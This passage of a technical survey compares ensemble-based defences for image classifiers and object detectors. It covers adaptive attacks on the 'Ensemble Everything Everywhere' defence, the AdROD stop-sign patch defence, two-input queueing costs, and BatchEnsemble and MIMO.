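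In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested the single-network version with the publicly released code. They found that the random changes and CrossMax both hid the gradients. To get around CrossMax, they built their attack on a copy of the system that averaged the layers' scores, then used the resulting images against the real system. The table shows robust accuracy as they strengthened the attack.

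| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Standard attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The first version of this evaluation had its own mistake. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. Changes could therefore reach 160/255, and reported accuracy fell almost to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort found the error, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected. The table gives their corrected results.

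Fort tested a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the network and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. He also argues that some successful attacks change what the picture shows. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of labels, most people chose the same wrong label as the network. Two images are too few to establish how common this is, but the result is a fair objection to counting every changed answer as a failure.

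Zhang and colleagues did not test the three-network combination that produced the 72% figure. The single network's remaining accuracy is above the near-zero accuracy of an undefended network but far below the 45% to 75% that adversarially trained networks keep on CIFAR-10.

### Passes, weights and training runs

Running one network on ten transformed copies of an input takes as many forward passes as running ten networks on the original, but only one network has to be trained and stored. A ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, which take up roughly 0.1 gigabytes at four bytes each, so ten separate networks need about 1 gigabyte. Giving each of the ten networks its own transformed copy adds almost no time, because making a copy is usually much faster than running a network on it.

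AdROD needs extra storage and takes longer to run. Its hypernetwork has about 10 million weights and the ordinary detector about 7 million, so together they take up less than a quarter of the space of ten separate detectors. But all ten generated detectors still have to run. Each takes 0.94 of the ordinary detector's running time, plus 0.17 to generate its weights and 0.04 to scramble the image. Including the ordinary detector and the merging step, a frame takes about 13 times as long to process as it would without the defence.

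On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, this reduced the processing rate from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 17 centimetres between frames at the higher rate and about two metres at the lower one.

Fewer detectors may sometimes be enough. When Wu and colleagues applied AdROD to Faster R-CNN, which has a different design, two generated detectors cut attack success from 63.5% to 9.0%, and four did no better.

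### Running the ensemble only when needed

Wu and colleagues also built an on-demand version of AdROD. It normally runs only the ordinary detector and tracks each object from frame to frame. An object that drives out of view or recedes usually shrinks before it disappears, while an attacked sign tends to vanish suddenly. If an object vanishes suddenly and stays missing for three frames, the system runs the generated detectors one at a time until they find it.

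The on-demand version processed 68.7 frames per second with no attack and averaged 13.9 during one. In the outdoor test, the patch succeeded in 5.8% of frames, compared with 2.5% when all ten detectors ran continuously. The extra detectors never start if the patch hides the sign from the beginning.

In simulated drives towards a patched stop sign, neither version missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the on-demand version occasionally missed one because it had too few frames to notice the sign, lose it and find it again. It missed more when Wu and colleagues limited perception to between five and ten updates per second. The continuous version missed none even at these lower rates, so slow perception was acceptable in this scenario. However, stopping for a sign is an easier test of reaction time than stopping for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

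Like the retry block from 1980s software research, AdROD runs extra attempts only after a check fails. Its check is weaker than an acceptance test because it registers when a sign disappears from the detections but can't determine whether the sign is still in the scene. Even so, it saves most of the computation.

### Waiting for a second input

Response time also depends on when the inputs arrive. In *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Two-input Machine Learning Systems*, Wakigami, Machida and Phung-Duc measured this with small single-board computers. Their system read each handwritten digit twice, once as the original image and once shifted up by one pixel, and gave an answer only if the two readings agreed. They ran the same trained network either on two boards, one for each version of the image, or on a single shared board.

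One pass took about 36 milliseconds. When inputs arrived at regular intervals, the answer came 48 milliseconds after the later input with two boards and 52 milliseconds after it with one. A system with a single input took 44 milliseconds. Sharing a board added only 4 milliseconds because the two versions arrived alternately, so the board could usually finish one before the other came. Two copies made from one camera frame are ready at the same time, so a shared board would need about 72 milliseconds to process them in turn.

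The two-board system used 12.03 watts and the shared-board system used 8.96 watts. Both figures include the boards that sent the images and compared the answers, so the difference is roughly the power one extra board uses.

The two-board system became much slower when the two versions arrived at random times. Its average response time, measured from the earlier input of each pair, was 3.5 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds for the shared board. One stream of inputs would get ahead of the other, and its images had to wait for their matches. The shared board avoided long queues by discarding surplus inputs, but it compared only 66% of the pairs.

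Makino, Phung-Duc and Machida had predicted this loss in *A Queueing Analysis of Multi-model Multi-input Machine Learning Systems*. Suppose both kinds of input arrive at random at the same average rate. The shared model processes one input, then searches the queue for one of the other kind, discarding any of the same kind it finds first. Each input it checks has an even chance of being the right kind, so it checks two on average. A completed pair therefore uses an average of three inputs instead of two, and the system completes only two thirds as many pairs as it could.

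Faster sensors can make up for this. In Makino and colleagues' calculations, raising the arrival rate of both inputs from 1.5 to 2.5 per unit of time increased the shared system's output from 1.0 to about 1.6 pairs. Two models in parallel produced 1.4 pairs from inputs arriving at rates of 1.4 and 1.5. These delays and losses matter mostly for separate, unsynchronised sensors, because copies of one image never have to wait for each other.

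Wakigami and colleagues found that at least 99.5% of the two-input systems' answers were correct, compared with 96.8% for the single-input system. The two-input systems gained accuracy by withholding doubtful answers rather than by giving more correct ones, since they could be right only when the network read both versions correctly. With random arrivals, the shared board could answer at most 66% of the time.

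### Several answers from one pass

Some networks produce several predictions for little more than the cost of one. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, reduce the storage by giving all members a shared table of weights W in each layer. Member i has two short lists of numbers, r and s, and its weights are

W_i(a, b) = W(a, b) · r_i(a) · s_i(b).

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds 1,024 numbers. Four ResNet-32 members sharing weights this way need 10% more weights than one network, while four separate networks need 300% more.

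With four members, BatchEnsemble does about four times the arithmetic of one network, but a graphics processor can handle all four as a single batch. This made it three times as fast as running four separate networks. A small onboard computer that is already busy would gain less from batching.

Wen and colleagues report accuracy and uncertainty estimates competitive with those of an ordinary ensemble. The benefit is less certain under distribution shift. Stickland and Murray's four-member BatchEnsemble did no better than one network on corrupted images with ordinary training, although it helped on clean images.

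*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) introduces MIMO (multi-input multi-output), a method that also reduces the arithmetic. It gives one network several image inputs and the same number of outputs. During training, the inputs are unrelated images, and each output is trained to label its own image. The other images don't help with this, so training splits the network into nearly separate subnetworks. At run time, the software feeds the same image into every input and averages the outputs.

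The extra inputs and outputs increased the number of weights by 0.03% and the arithmetic by 0.01%. The subnetworks' predictions disagreed about as much as those of separately trained networks, and more than those of BatchEnsemble's members. A network with several outputs but only one image input gave nearly identical predictions at every output.

The table compares the costs of four members, relative to one ordinary network.

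| System | Passes per image | Stored weights | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, four copies | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Four networks, same image | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Four networks, each with its own copy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 4, as one batch | about 1.1 | 1 |
| MIMO | 1 | about 1 | 1 |

MIMO's subnetworks share the capacity of one network, so each becomes less accurate as more are added. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that three or four usually work best. On ImageNet, where one network has less capacity to spare, Havasi and colleagues sometimes gave several inputs the same image during training. This let the subnetworks share useful features but made them less diverse.

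Havasi and colleagues report that MIMO outperforms earlier methods at the same running time on CIFAR and ImageNet, including shifted versions of both. MIMO therefore keeps an ensemble's diversity and some of its gain in accuracy with almost no extra computation. It lacks the protection that physically separate models provide when weights are damaged, because nearly all its weights are in one network.
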